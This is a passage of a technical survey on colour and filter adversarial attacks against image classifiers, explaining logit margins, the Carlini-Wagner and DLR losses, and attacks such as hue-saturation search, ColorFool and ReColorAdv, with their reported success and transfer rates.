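# Colour and filter attacks on image classifiers, and how their classification margins are measured

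## How a classifier's margin is measured and what makes an attack unrestricted

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that takes the pixels of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. An adversarial example is a picture built or altered so that the classifier returns a wrong label while a person still sees the right one. Most research deals with changes too faint to notice. Colour and filter attacks, which researchers have published since 2018, instead rotate the hues of a photograph or bend its tone curves, as photo-editing software does, without changing the shapes of the objects. The colour values of individual pixels may change greatly.

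Papers on these attacks usually lead with a success rate, the share of attacked images whose predicted label changes or, if the attacker chose a label in advance, becomes that label. This rate is easy to compute, but it doesn't measure how decisively the wrong label won or whether people would take the image for an ordinary photograph. Human viewers have to judge how the image looks. How decisively the wrong label won is measured by a margin, a term used for several different quantities.

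### Logits and three kinds of margin

A classifier first computes one raw score per class. These scores are its logits, and Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write them as $Z$ with the class as subscript. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one, which people read as probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{Z_i}}{\sum_j e^{Z_j}}$$

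Softmax keeps the order of the scores, so the predicted label is simply the class with the highest logit.

An untargeted attack aims for any wrong label, while a targeted attack aims for a particular wrong label, the target, which is harder. How much harder depends on how the target is chosen, so a targeted success rate means little without the rule for choosing targets. In Carlini and Wagner's attacks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the average size of the pixel change was 1.76 for random targets, 1.36 for the easiest target for each image and 2.60 for the most difficult.

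Write $y$ for the true class and $t$ for the target. Three differences between logits then matter:

- The true-class margin is $Z_y - \max_{i \neq y} Z_i$, the true class's logit minus the highest other logit. It is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is fooled.
- The target margin is $Z_t - \max_{i \neq t} Z_i$, the target's logit minus the highest other logit. It is positive when a targeted attack succeeds.
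- The true-to-target gap is $Z_t - Z_y$. It is positive when the target outscores the true class, whatever the remaining classes are doing.

Take a classifier with three classes and a photograph of a cat. The attacker wants the label "dog" and recolours the picture, with this result:

| Class | Role | Logit before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | true class | 9 | 2 | 0.6% |
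| Dog | target | 4 | 5 | 11.8% |
| Fox | neither | 6 | 7 | 87.6% |

The classifier now predicts "fox", even though the true-to-target gap has risen from −5 to +3. The target margin is 5 − 7 = −2, so the targeted attack has failed. The true-class margin is 2 − 7 = −5, so an untargeted attack would have succeeded. A larger gap would not have helped by itself. If the cat's logit fell to −20 and the other two stayed the same, the gap would be 25 and the classifier would still predict "fox".

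The target margin can never exceed the gap, because the true class is one of the rivals over which the maximum runs. A positive gap guarantees that some other class scores higher than the true class, so the gap is a reasonable score for tests in which any wrong label counts. *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (2022) describes such a test, with the true-to-target gap as its loss, and reports a more reliable evaluation than two standard attacks gave. A positive gap does not show that a targeted attack reached its target, because a third class may score higher than the target.

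### The Carlini and Wagner loss

An attacker with full access to a network (a white-box attacker) can compute how each logit responds to each pixel, or to each parameter of a colour filter, and follow that gradient. For this the attacker needs a loss, a single number to push down. Most of the colour attacks that use gradients borrow theirs from Carlini and Wagner, who gave it in a targeted form:

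$$f_t = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z_i - Z_t,\; -\kappa\right)$$

The inner difference is the target margin with its sign reversed. Lowering the loss raises the target margin, up to the confidence level $\kappa$ (kappa), which the attacker sets in logits. Carlini and Wagner printed no untargeted version. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *Adversarial Image Color Transformations in Explicit Color Filter Space*, needed one for their photo-filter attack and wrote it as

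$$f_u = \max\left(Z_y - \max_{i \neq y} Z_i,\; -\kappa\right)$$

Here the inner difference is the true-class margin itself, and the attack drives it down to $-\kappa$.

Let $j$ be the strongest rival of the target. While the target margin is below $\kappa$, the gradient of the targeted loss is $\nabla Z_j - \nabla Z_t$, so each step lowers the rival's logit and raises the target's. In the example above, the rival is the fox, and with $\kappa = 0$ the loss is 2. The cat's logit does not affect the loss until the cat becomes the strongest rival again. Once the target margin passes $\kappa$, the outer maximum keeps the loss at the constant $-\kappa$, so its gradient is zero. (At exactly $\kappa$ the loss has a corner, and the slope used there depends on the software's convention.) The untargeted loss also becomes constant when the true-class margin drops below $-\kappa$.

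What happens next depends on the rest of the objective. Carlini and Wagner minimise the squared distance from the original picture plus a constant times this loss. When the loss is flat, only the distance term has any effect, and it moves the picture back towards the original until the margin falls below $\kappa$ and the loss becomes active again. The finished picture therefore tends to have a margin close to $\kappa$. In a colour attack without a distance term, nothing moves the picture in either direction once the loss is flat. In both cases, an average margin near $\kappa$ mostly reflects the attacker's choice of $\kappa$. The more informative results are whether a transformation with few parameters could reach $\kappa$ at all and how it changed the picture in doing so.

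With $\kappa = 0$, an attack only has to get the image misclassified, by any margin. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) warns that a slight further change to such an image may restore the original label. *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification* (2020) includes a run with $\kappa = \infty$, where the loss never flattens and the attack continues until it has used all its steps.

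Carlini and Wagner set $\kappa$ to zero in their main experiments and raised it only for transfer, the effect of a picture on a model that the attacker did not use. They trained two MNIST networks on separate halves of the training data, attacked one and showed the resulting pictures to the other. The share of pictures that fooled the second network rose linearly as $\kappa$ went from 0 to 20, then levelled off near 100%. The attacks made small pixel changes to grey digits, so the figure of 20 does not carry over to other settings, but the experiment is why later researchers consider a large margin useful.

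### Why probability is a poor gauge of a large margin

Many papers report "confidence", the softmax probability of the winning class. This works for narrow wins but fails for wide ones, because softmax turns differences between the logits $Z$ into ratios, so the odds of class $a$ against class $b$ are $e^{Z_a - Z_b}$. The following figures assume only two classes.

| Gap in logits | Odds | Probability of the winner |
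|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| 10 | about 22,000 to 1 | 99.995% |
| 20 | about 485 million to 1 | 99.9999998% |
| 30 | about 10 trillion to 1 | 99.99999999999% |

The last three rows all print as 100% in a paper that rounds to one decimal place. In the 32-bit arithmetic that neural networks commonly use, a probability within about 3 × 10⁻⁸ of 1 rounds to exactly 1, which happens in the two-class case when the logits differ by a little over 17. Beyond this point the probability no longer shows how large the margin is, and its gradient vanishes.

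That loss of gradient hampers attacks as well as measurement. Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidate losses on 1,000 random MNIST cases. Two of them use the same difference between the target class and its best rival, one computed in probabilities and the other in logits. In one of their set-ups, the logit version succeeded every time, while the probability version succeeded in 80% of cases with the easiest target, 44% with a random one and 18% with the most difficult. For a related loss, cross-entropy (the negative logarithm of a class's probability), they measured an average gradient of about one millionth near the original picture and about one half at the nearest adversarial one. No fixed weight can balance a distance term against a loss whose gradient changes that much between the two pictures.

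In *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, however, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) built an untargeted attack using a probability margin, defined as the highest wrong-class probability minus the true class's probability. They tested it on 29 networks from the top of a public robustness leaderboard, using the photograph datasets CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and report that it beat the existing single attacks. Their explanation is that every logit enters the softmax denominator, so the gradient keeps several wrong classes as possible directions and gives more weight to the leading one as it approaches the true class's probability.

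The result probably differs from the MNIST one because the attacks use the gradient differently. Xie and colleagues take steps that depend only on the gradient's sign, so a tiny gradient moves a pixel as far as a large one, provided it has not rounded to zero. A probability margin can evidently work well as a loss, but it is a poor measure of the outcome because it cannot exceed 1, and leads of 10 and 30 logits both give a margin of almost 1.

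### Why logit margins do not compare across models

Margins measured in logits have no upper limit, unlike margins measured in probabilities, but they also have no fixed unit. Multiplying all of a network's logits by 100 makes its margins 100 times larger without changing the label it gives any picture.

This has happened in practice, through a defence called defensive distillation. The defender trains a first network with a softmax that divides all logits by a constant, the temperature. The defender then trains a second network of the same shape at the same temperature, using the first network's output probabilities as labels, and runs it with the ordinary softmax. The second network learns larger logits in order to produce sharp probabilities despite the division. Carlini and Wagner found that, at temperature 100, the absolute values of the logits summed to an average of 5.8 in the ordinary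 network and 482 in the distilled one.

The distilled network's margins made it look robust, and the success rate of earlier attacks fell from 95% to 0.5%. Those attacks failed because probabilities and gradients had rounded to zero. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which uses the logits directly, succeeded on every image. Across temperatures from 1 to 100, they found almost no correlation (−0.05) between temperature and the pixel change the attack needed. Adversarial images made on an ordinary network also transferred to a distilled one, although near-certain transfer required $\kappa = 40$ instead of 20.

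Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, reproduced this scaling problem on a published CIFAR-10 defence. They attacked it using projected gradient descent with cross-entropy as the loss. This attack takes repeated small gradient steps and, after each one, brings the image back within a limit on pixel changes. With the network's original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero, so the defence seemed strong. Dividing the logits by a constant, which changes no decision, showed that the defence was much weaker. They point out that the Carlini and Wagner loss also depends on scale, so an extreme rescaling could in principle make it fail too.

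Their remedy is the difference-of-logits-ratio loss. Sort the logits from highest to lowest and write $Z_{(1)}$ for the highest, $Z_{(3)}$ for the third highest and so on. Then

$$\text{DLR} = \frac{\max_{i \neq y} Z_i - Z_y}{Z_{(1)} - Z_{(3)}}$$

The numerator is the true-class margin with its sign reversed, and the denominator is another difference between logits. Adding the same constant to every logit therefore leaves the ratio unchanged, as does multiplying every logit by the same positive factor. For the cat before the attack, with logits 9, 6 and 4, the ratio is −3/5 = −0.6. If the logits are multiplied by 100, it is −300/500, which is still −0.6. The ratio lies between −1 and 0 while the classifier is right and becomes positive when the predicted label changes.

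On 43 defended networks, Croce and Hein's version of projected gradient descent left an average accuracy of 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the Carlini and Wagner loss and 48.53% with the ratio (lower means a stronger attack). The last two averages are close, but on single networks the Carlini and Wagner loss did up to 21% worse than the ratio and never more than 5% better. The reason to normalise is therefore to guard against occasional bad failures.

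As a gauge of how badly a classifier is fooled, though, the ratio has limits. Once the true class has dropped to third place, numerator and denominator are the same difference and the value is 1, whether the wrong class leads by 5 logits or by 500. Croce and Hein's targeted version has a further catch. Its numerator is the true-to-target gap,

$$\text{Targeted DLR} = \frac{Z_t - Z_y}{Z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(Z_{(3)} + Z_{(4)}\right)}$$

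so it can be positive while a third class wins. For their purpose, finding any error at all, this does no harm.

Measuring a margin as a distance in the picture also gives it a unit. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, define the input margin as the size of the smallest pixel change that alters the label. Computing it exactly is infeasible for deep networks, so they asked whether the logit margin, which takes one run of the network, ranks pictures in the same order. They prove that the logit margin can separate fragile from sturdy pictures at every threshold if and only if the two orders agree. The orders agreed well for most of the robustly trained CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks they examined, with correlations of up to 0.86, but only weakly for two of the CIFAR-10 networks.

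That ranking applies to pictures within one network. Comparing networks also requires the Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how fast the margin can change per unit of pixel change. The input margin is at least the logit margin divided by this constant. Multiplying all logits by 100 multiplies both the logit margin and the constant by 100, so their quotient doesn't change. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) therefore considers large logit margins and small Lipschitz constants together when it uses the margin as a measure of robustness. A lead of 10 logits on one network can't be equated with a lead of 10 on another without measuring the scale of both. These distances measure pixel changes, and the correlations of Ngnawé and colleagues don't establish how far a picture's hue can be shifted before its label changes.

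### Colour spaces

A digital picture normally stores each pixel as three numbers for red, green and blue (RGB), and the networks here take those numbers as input. RGB works well for screens but less well for describing colour. HSV describes the same pixel by its hue (an angle on the colour wheel), saturation (how far the colour is from grey) and value (roughly, brightness), so a program can turn every red thing green by changing only the hue. CIELAB (Lab) and the related CIELUV split a colour into lightness and two colour axes, which in Lab run from green to red and from blue to yellow. The International Commission on Illumination designed both spaces so that equal distances would look like roughly equal differences to the eye.

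An attacker can choose new colours in any of these spaces and convert the result to RGB before passing it to the network. According to Zhao and colleagues, the earliest colour attack shifted hue and saturation in HSV, and a later one recoloured images using the two colour axes of Lab. Their own filter treats the red, green and blue channels separately.

### Norm-bounded and unrestricted attacks

Most adversarial research limits the change to a picture with a norm, a formula for the size of the change. The usual three are L0 (the number of pixels changed), L2 (the total size, calculated like distance in ordinary geometry) and L-infinity (the largest change to any single value). An attack under such a limit is called norm-bounded. Xie and colleagues allow an L-infinity change of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, or about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Turning a pure red pixel pure green, a third of the way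 round the colour wheel, lowers its red value from 1 to 0 and raises its green value from 0 to 1. That is an L-infinity change of 1, about 32 times the limit, even though the edges in the picture may not have moved.

Carlini and Wagner conceded that no norm measures human perception perfectly. A norm is still useful in practice because it lets researchers assume, without asking anyone, that a picture very close to a photograph labelled "cat" still shows a cat. In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Shu and colleagues (2018) stated this assumption and dropped it. They defined an unrestricted adversarial example as any realistic-looking image on which the classifier disagrees with human judgement. This includes norm-bounded examples and, read strictly, the classifier's everyday mistakes on untouched photographs, since the definition mentions no original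 picture and no attacker. Because Song and colleagues generated their images from scratch, they had no original labels to use, so they paid five online workers to label each image and took the majority vote.

Colour attacks lie between these cases. They start from a labelled photograph and usually replace the limit on pixel changes with a parameter bound, which limits the settings of the transformation, such as how steeply a tone curve may rise. Zhao and colleagues justify the larger changes by arguing that an attacker's target audience seldom has the original for comparison, so the altered picture only has to be "non-suspicious" by itself, rather than indistinguishable from the original. The argument is sound, but checking whether a picture looks suspicious requires a survey, whereas the size of a pixel change can be computed.

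*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest whose rules rely on human judgement. Defenders submit a model that answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain" for any image. Attackers get the model with its code and weights, and may submit any image. They win if the model makes a confident mistake, meaning it names one class while all the human judges name the other. At least three judges look at each submission. The object must fill at least half of the image, be whole and unobstructed, and not be a drawing or a toy. If any judge is unsure, the image is excluded.

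A model that always abstained would never err, so the contest also requires it to label 80% of a private set of clean photographs correctly. It may abstain on everything else. Half of the prize money was to go to the first defence that survived 90 days of attacks after the organisers had offered a prize for breaking it. Defences first faced a warm-up against three fixed attacks, two that alter pixels and one that shifts and rotates the picture. Brown and colleagues showed that passing the warm-up would prove little. They stopped both pixel attacks with a few lines of code that add random noise to the input and round the output to 0 or 1. This hides the signals that those attacks follow but does not fix the underlying weakness.

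The contest lets defenders abstain by any rule, and the simplest is to abstain whenever the leading class's margin is below a threshold. An attack with $\kappa = 0$ achieves nothing against such a model, because the wrong class leads by too little and the model abstains. The attacker has to find an image that the model gets wrong by more than the threshold but that is still obvious to every judge. On some models that may be hard. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) describes a network trained for robustness on the bird-or-bicycle photographs. Adversarial pictures of bicycles made against it had visible features of birds, and vice versa. Judges who must agree unanimously would presumably reject many of those. Changing only the colours of a bicycle picture does not add a beak, so a recoloured picture has a better chance of being accepted.

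The contest rules do not require an image to look untouched. A purple bird is admissible if everyone sees a bird. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, a framework for testing such pictures on people, set a stricter standard. Their definition starts from an original image that has one correct label and that the model classifies correctly, and from a transformation that no norm on the pixels defines. The altered image is an unrestricted adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

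1. People give the altered image the same label, by their most frequent answer, as they give the original.
2. The model's label for the altered image differs from that human label.
3. People's average rating of how modified the image looks differs from their average rating for originals by no more than a tolerance, which Fazlija and colleagues set at 0.2 in their own analysis.

Under the starting assumptions, an attack does not succeed if the model had already misclassified the original picture, or if the attack only moves the picture from one defensible label to another. The third condition compares the altered picture with the source collection, not with an ideal photograph, so a picture from an old, low-resolution dataset may still look old and low-resolution after it is altered. The definition excludes images made from scratch, like those of Song and colleagues, but includes attacks that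 keep a norm limit inside a generative model's internal representation, because that limit does not apply to the pixels themselves.

The third condition is hard for colour attacks to meet. The ones that Fazlija and colleagues tested failed it, so the resulting images are not unrestricted adversarial examples under their definition. A broader definition, which fits the whole family of colour attacks, includes any image made without a norm limit on pixel changes that a person still labels correctly and the classifier does not. How natural the image looks is then measured separately. Neither definition sets a minimum margin, so a wrong label that leads by 0.01 logits counts as much as one that leads by 40.

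## Random search over hue and saturation, 2018–2019

*Semantic Adversarial Examples* (Hosseini and Poovendran, 2018) introduced the earliest colour attack, which tries random colours for an image until the classifier mislabels it. The attack needs neither a gradient nor a loss. Its motivation is what psychologists call the shape bias, people's tendency to name unfamiliar objects by shape more than by colour. By the same reasoning, a classifier that can recognise horses should recognise a horse of any colour.

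### One hue shift and one saturation shift per picture

The program converts the picture from RGB to HSV, with each component on a scale from 0 to 1. It draws a hue shift $\delta_H$ and a saturation shift $\delta_S$, applies both to every pixel and leaves the value alone:

$$H' = (H + \delta_H) \bmod 1, \qquad S' = \min(1, \max(0, S + \delta_S)), \qquad V' = V$$

Hue wraps around the colour wheel, while saturation is clipped to the range 0 to 1. A red pixel with RGB values (0.8, 0.2, 0.2) has hue 0, saturation 0.75 and value 0.8. Shifting its hue by $\delta_H = 1/3$ and its saturation by $\delta_S = -0.25$ turns it a soft green, (0.4, 0.8, 0.4). A hue shift alone does not change a grey pixel, which takes on a tint only if its saturation rises.

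Hosseini and Poovendran apply one hue shift and one saturation shift to the whole picture, because giving each pixel its own random shifts would look noisy. They keep the value fixed to preserve the object's structure. This preserves the structure only roughly, because the value is the largest of the red, green and blue components. Pure yellow and pure blue both have a value of 1, although yellow looks far lighter, so a hue shift can still change the contrast between an object and its background.

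The search runs for at most $N = 1000$ trials. On trial $i$, counted from 0, the program draws the hue shift from the whole colour wheel and the saturation shift from the interval between $-i/N$ and $i/N$. The first trial therefore changes only the hue, and on trial 100 the saturation can shift by at most 0.1. The program stops as soon as the predicted label differs from the original one. The attack uses only the classifier's predicted label, so it is a black-box attack.

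Hosseini and Poovendran tested three networks on CIFAR-10, whose small photographs fall into ten classes:

| Network | Accuracy on original images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, ordinary training | 93.6% | 5.7% |
| Network by Madry and colleagues, trained against norm-bounded attacks | 87.3% | 8.4% |
| VGG16, trained on original and colour-shifted images | 89.9% | 69.1% |

The first random hue fooled the ordinary VGG16 on more than 14% of the images. Adversarial training (training on attacked images) hardly helped the second network, because the attacks used in its training made small pixel changes. The third network was trained on images with random colour shifts that had not been selected to fool it. It resisted the attack much better, but its accuracy on original images was 3.7 points lower. Hosseini and Poovendran caution that it had probably not learned to rely on shape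 and would remain vulnerable to other changes that preserve the object.

The attack can also target a chosen label by continuing until that label appears. This succeeded in 35.4% of cases on images that VGG16 had classified correctly. Each CIFAR-10 image has nine wrong classes, so the attack could produce about three of them for an average image. Many labels never appear because the attack varies only two numbers. Hosseini and Poovendran give no logits or probabilities for the targeted or untargeted attack, so their results show how often the label changed but not the margin.

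### Implausible colours and ColorFool's answer

The shape bias explains why people can still name a recoloured object, but a green face still looks implausible. Bhattad, Chong and colleagues objected in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) that people can easily distinguish the hue-shifted images from real ones. *EdgeFool* (2019), which describes an attack that sharpens details, attributes severe distortion to the random choice of colours. Hosseini and Poovendran had partly foreseen this problem and kept saturation shifts small because extreme ones look unnatural, but they set no limit on the hue.

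In November 2019, Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro (2019), in *ColorFool*, proposed to keep the random search and restrict the colours according to what the picture shows. A second neural network first divides the picture into regions, using 150 categories such as wall or tree. ColorFool treats four kinds of region as sensitive, because odd colours there would catch a viewer's eye: people, vegetation, water and sky. It then shifts the two colour axes of Lab, $a$ (green at −128, red at +127) and $b$ (blue at −128, yellow at +127), and leaves the lightness $L$ alone. On trial $n$ of at most $N$, a pixel changes as follows:

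$$(L,\; a,\; b) \;\to\; \left(L,\;\; a + \tfrac{n}{N}\, r_a,\;\; b + \tfrac{n}{N}\, r_b\right)$$

The program draws the shifts $r_a$ and $r_b$ at random from a range that depends on the region. Here $a_{\min}$ and $a_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest values of $a$ in the region before the attack, and likewise for $b$.

| Region | Range of $r_a$ | Range of $r_b$ | Colours after a full shift |
|---|---|---|---|
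| Person | 0 | 0 | unchanged |
| Vegetation | $-128 - a_{\min}$ to $-a_{\max}$ | $-b_{\min}$ to $127 - b_{\max}$ | between green and yellow |
| Water and sky | $-128 - a_{\min}$ to $-a_{\max}$ | $-128 - b_{\min}$ to $-b_{\max}$ | between green and blue |
| Everything else | −127 to 128 | −127 to 128 | any |

Suppose the $a$ values of a sky run from −10 to 5 and its $b$ values from −40 to −10. The full shift then lies between −118 and −5 in $a$ and between −88 and 10 in $b$. A tenth of the way through the trials, the program applies only a tenth of the shift it draws. $r_a$ is always negative in this example, so the sky can only become less red. By the same rule, a sunset can only turn greener and bluer, which may look less natural than the original.

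After each trial the program converts the picture back to RGB, brings any out-of-range colour values into range and runs the classifier on the result. It stops at the first trial that changes the label. Shamsabadi and colleagues describe no targeted version. The program could easily be changed to stop only at a chosen label, but one of their experiments suggests that this would often fail. They attacked each of 13 ImageNet photographs 500 times, and for most photographs the great majority of runs ended in the same wrong class, so the wrong label apparently depends more on the photograph than on the random draws.

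To show that ColorFool's images look natural, Shamsabadi and colleagues used NIMA, a neural network that predicts how highly people would rate a photograph. For attacks on the network ResNet-50 with ImageNet photographs, the average score was 5.23 for the originals, 5.24 for ColorFool's images and 4.80 for hue-shifted images. But a variant of ColorFool without protected regions also scored 5.24, even though Shamsabadi and colleagues call its colours unrealistic. NIMA's scores evidently don't reflect the implausible colours that the protected regions are meant to prevent, so they are no evidence that the protection works.

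The list of protected regions is also short. *Natural Color Fool* (2022), which describes a later colour attack, criticises ColorFool for relying on a hand-picked list and for leaving the colours uncontrolled everywhere else. This is a serious gap on ImageNet, where about 400 of the 1,000 classes are animals, because ColorFool may give a dog or a bird any colour. It prevents blue skin and purple grass, but often doesn't protect the object that the classifier has to identify.

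### Success on the attacked network and on others

Shamsabadi and colleagues ran both attacks on ResNet-50, ResNet-18 and the older, weaker AlexNet. They used 3,000 scenes from Places365, the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 3,000 photographs from ImageNet. Each cell below gives the success rate of the hue and saturation attack, then ColorFool's, in per cent. Where images made to attack one network were tested on another, the figures measure transfer.

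| Attacked network | Tested network | Places365 | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | 93.6 / 95.9 | 86.3 / 97.5 | 88.9 / 91.7 |
| ResNet-50 | ResNet-18 | 56.3 / 33.4 | 42.9 / 25.4 | 54.0 / 34.8 |
| ResNet-50 | AlexNet | 71.3 / 49.1 | 70.4 / 64.1 | 76.9 / 59.2 |
| ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | 48.0 / 26.7 | 33.9 / 41.5 | 42.2 / 22.3 |
| ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 | 95.4 / 97.1 | 89.8 / 97.1 | 93.1 / 93.4 |
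| ResNet-18 | AlexNet | 71.4 / 47.5 | 70.5 / 69.6 | 75.7 / 54.3 |
| AlexNet | ResNet-50 | 42.4 / 17.1 | 15.5 / 5.9 | 35.9 / 11.4 |
| AlexNet | ResNet-18 | 46.6 / 15.7 | 19.1 / 5.5 | 43.1 / 14.7 |
| AlexNet | AlexNet | 99.0 / 99.8 | 99.3 / 100 | 99.4 / 99.5 |

ColorFool does slightly better on every attacked network, but the hue and saturation attack transfers better in 17 of the 18 other comparisons. The ImageNet column also shows that the hue and saturation attack scales to complex datasets against ordinary networks, contrary to a further complaint by Bhattad and colleagues.

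These rates count any change from the network's original prediction as a success, even if that prediction was wrong. ColorFool changed ResNet-50's label on 91.7% of the ImageNet photographs, but *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* (Shamsabadi, Oh and Cavallaro, 2020) reports that the network classified 16.0% correctly after the attack. Only 8.3% of the photographs kept their original label, so the attack must have corrected a wrong prediction on at least 7.7% of them.

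Results on defended networks are mixed. On CIFAR-10, the hue and saturation attack succeeded on 86.7% of images against an ordinary ResNet-110, and on 96.6% against one with adversarial training and a loss designed to keep the classes apart inside the network. ColorFool succeeded on more than 99% against both. This agrees with the 2018 finding that training against pixel noise doesn't protect against colour changes. On ImageNet, however, Fazlija and colleagues reran the hue and saturation attack in 2025 on a ResNet-50 trained against L-infinity changes of 4/255, and only 14.2% of attempts succeeded. They used only photographs that showed a single object and that the network classified correctly, so the figure isn't strictly comparable with the 88.9% in the table, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the training gave some protection.

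### Why the first label change tends to leave a small margin

Both attacks return the first image whose true-class margin is negative (assuming that the original label was right), which corresponds to $\kappa = 0$ in Carlini and Wagner's loss. ColorFool's margin is likely to be only slightly negative because its shifts grow over successive trials. Suppose that a given pair of random shifts changes the label once the scale $n/N$ reaches 0.30. Trials with that pair at scales 0.05 and 0.25 both fail. By the time the scale reaches 0.35, some pair has usually succeeded already, often just past the point where the label changes. The hue and saturation attack is less likely to stop at such a narrow margin, because only its saturation shift starts small. Its hue shift can reach the far side of the colour wheel on the first trial and put the image well inside the region of a wrong class.

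Shamsabadi and colleagues do not report logits or winning probabilities for ColorFool, so the evidence on its margins is indirect. In their later paper on filters, they report that the true class was among ResNet-50's five highest-scoring classes for 90.6% of the original ImageNet photographs, 87.2% after ColorFool and 76.0% after the hue and saturation attack. The wrong labels were also often closely related to the true ones. Of 390 dog photographs, ColorFool caused 317 to be classified as another breed. Narrow margins would produce results like these, although rank does not measure margin directly, since a class in second place may trail by 20 logits.

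JPEG compression at the highest quality setting tests the point more directly, because it changes a picture very little. The same paper reports the success rates on ResNet-50 before and after it:

| Attack | Before compression | After compression | Share that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool, which seeks the smallest pixel change | 98.3% | 36.4% | 37% |
| ColorFool | 91.7% | 61.4% | 67% |
| Hue and saturation shifts | 89.0% | 73.7% | 83% |
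| Repeated gradient steps towards the least likely class | 100% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

The order matches the attacks' stopping rules. DeepFool is designed to stop just beyond the decision boundary, and ColorFool approaches that boundary gradually, while the hue and saturation attack can jump past it. Gradient steps towards the least likely class move the image far from its original label. A barely visible change undid roughly a third of ColorFool's successful attacks.

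Much heavier compression, at quality 25, left ColorFool's success rate at 66.4%, slightly above the rate for light compression. Heavy compression also causes errors of its own, which may hide some of the labels it corrects. Even so, the figures suggest that many of ColorFool's successes have narrow margins while others are fairly secure, and an average margin would hide this mixture. Bhattad and colleagues' colour attack, from the same year, used a different stopping rule. It continued until the image was classified as the target class and that class's probability had settled.

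### Whether randomness helps transfer

Shamsabadi and colleagues suggest that ColorFool transfers better than norm-bounded attacks because it changes colours at random. An attack that follows one network's gradient for many steps, they argue, overfits to that network. They compare ColorFool with the Basic Iterative Method (BIM), which takes repeated gradient steps under an L-infinity limit. When both attacks were run on ResNet-50 with ImageNet photographs, 12.3% of BIM's images also fooled ResNet-18, compared with 34.8% of ColorFool's.

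Besides using gradients, BIM differs from ColorFool in making tiny changes that vary from pixel to pixel, while ColorFool's changes are large and smooth. Randomness can't explain the difference between the two random attacks, and the hue and saturation attack still leads, with 54.0%. Shamsabadi and colleagues attribute this to its larger colour changes across the whole image.

Attacks without random colours are the stronger test. EdgeFool trains a network by gradient descent to enhance the details of a picture. In the results that Shamsabadi and colleagues published in 2020, 35.7% of EdgeFool's images made on ResNet-50 fooled ResNet-18, compared with 34.6% for ColorFool and 40.7% for FilterFool, their own gradient-trained filter for enhancing details. On AlexNet, ColorFool was first with 59.2%, ahead of FilterFool with 52.3% and EdgeFool with 51.2%. For images made on AlexNet and shown to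 ResNet-50, ColorFool was last with 11.4%, behind EdgeFool with 27.2% and FilterFool with 32.4%. Transfer also rose with the strength of the filter, although the method of finding the images stayed the same.

The idea of overfitting still has some support. In the same results, a single gradient step towards the least likely class transferred from ResNet-50 to ResNet-18 in 48.3% of cases, while repeated steps towards that class transferred in only 17.3%. But a single step isn't random either, and it may also change the pixels more. Avoiding a close fit to one network probably helps transfer, and random search is one of several ways to do that. The size and smoothness of the change explain more of the results. Isolating the effect of randomness requires searching the same filter both at random and by gradient, as later work on photo filters did.

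The stopping rule probably also affects transfer. A small colour shift tends to fool a weak network such as AlexNet, so ColorFool stops early, and the resulting image seldom fools a ResNet. With a stronger network, the search continues to larger shifts, which then fool AlexNet more often.

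## Colour changes found by gradient descent, 2019

Two attacks from 2019 follow the classifier's gradient, so each step builds on the last, whereas the trials in a random search are independent. This lets them adjust thousands of numbers, while the hue and saturation attack varied only two. ReColorAdv adjusts a function that replaces every colour in a picture with another, and it limits how far each colour can change. cAdv steers a neural network that adds colour to black-and-white photographs, and it sets no such limit.

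### ReColorAdv's single function for all colours

Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, start from a contrast with ordinary pixel attacks, which add a separate number to each pixel value. A functional attack chooses one function $f$ and applies it to every pixel:

$$(x_1, \ldots, x_n) \;\to\; (f(x_1), \ldots, f(x_n))$$

Pixels that had the same colour before the attack still have the same colour afterwards. If $f$ lightens a certain red, it does so everywhere in the picture, which helps preserve outlines and shading. The hue and saturation attack is a simple case of the same idea.

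ReColorAdv allows a far more flexible function. Laidlaw and Feizi lay a regular grid of points $g_1, \ldots, g_m$ over colour space and store an output colour $\theta_j$ for each point. The program maps any colour between the points by trilinear interpolation, which averages the outputs of the eight grid points that form a cube around it, giving nearer points more weight.

Each cube corner's weight is the product of one factor per axis. Suppose a colour lies a quarter of the way along the first axis, halfway along the second and at the start of the third. The factors for the near and far ends are then 0.75 and 0.25 on the first axis, 0.5 and 0.5 on the second, and 1 and 0 on the third. Two corners therefore have a weight of 0.375, two have 0.125 and the other four have zero.

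The RGB version has 25 grid points along each axis. The CIELUV version has 16 for lightness and 32 for each of the two colour axes. Either way the function has nearly 50,000 adjustable numbers, although many belong to colours that a given picture doesn't contain. A CIFAR-10 picture has only 3,072 numbers, so the function could change many of its pixels almost individually if nothing made similar colours change in similar ways.

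A smoothness term ties them. It compares the shift at each grid point with the shifts at its neighbours $\mathcal{N}(g_j)$:

$$L_{\text{smooth}} = \sum_{j} \sum_{g_k \in \mathcal{N}(g_j)} \big\| (f(g_j) - g_j) - (f(g_k) - g_k) \big\|_2$$

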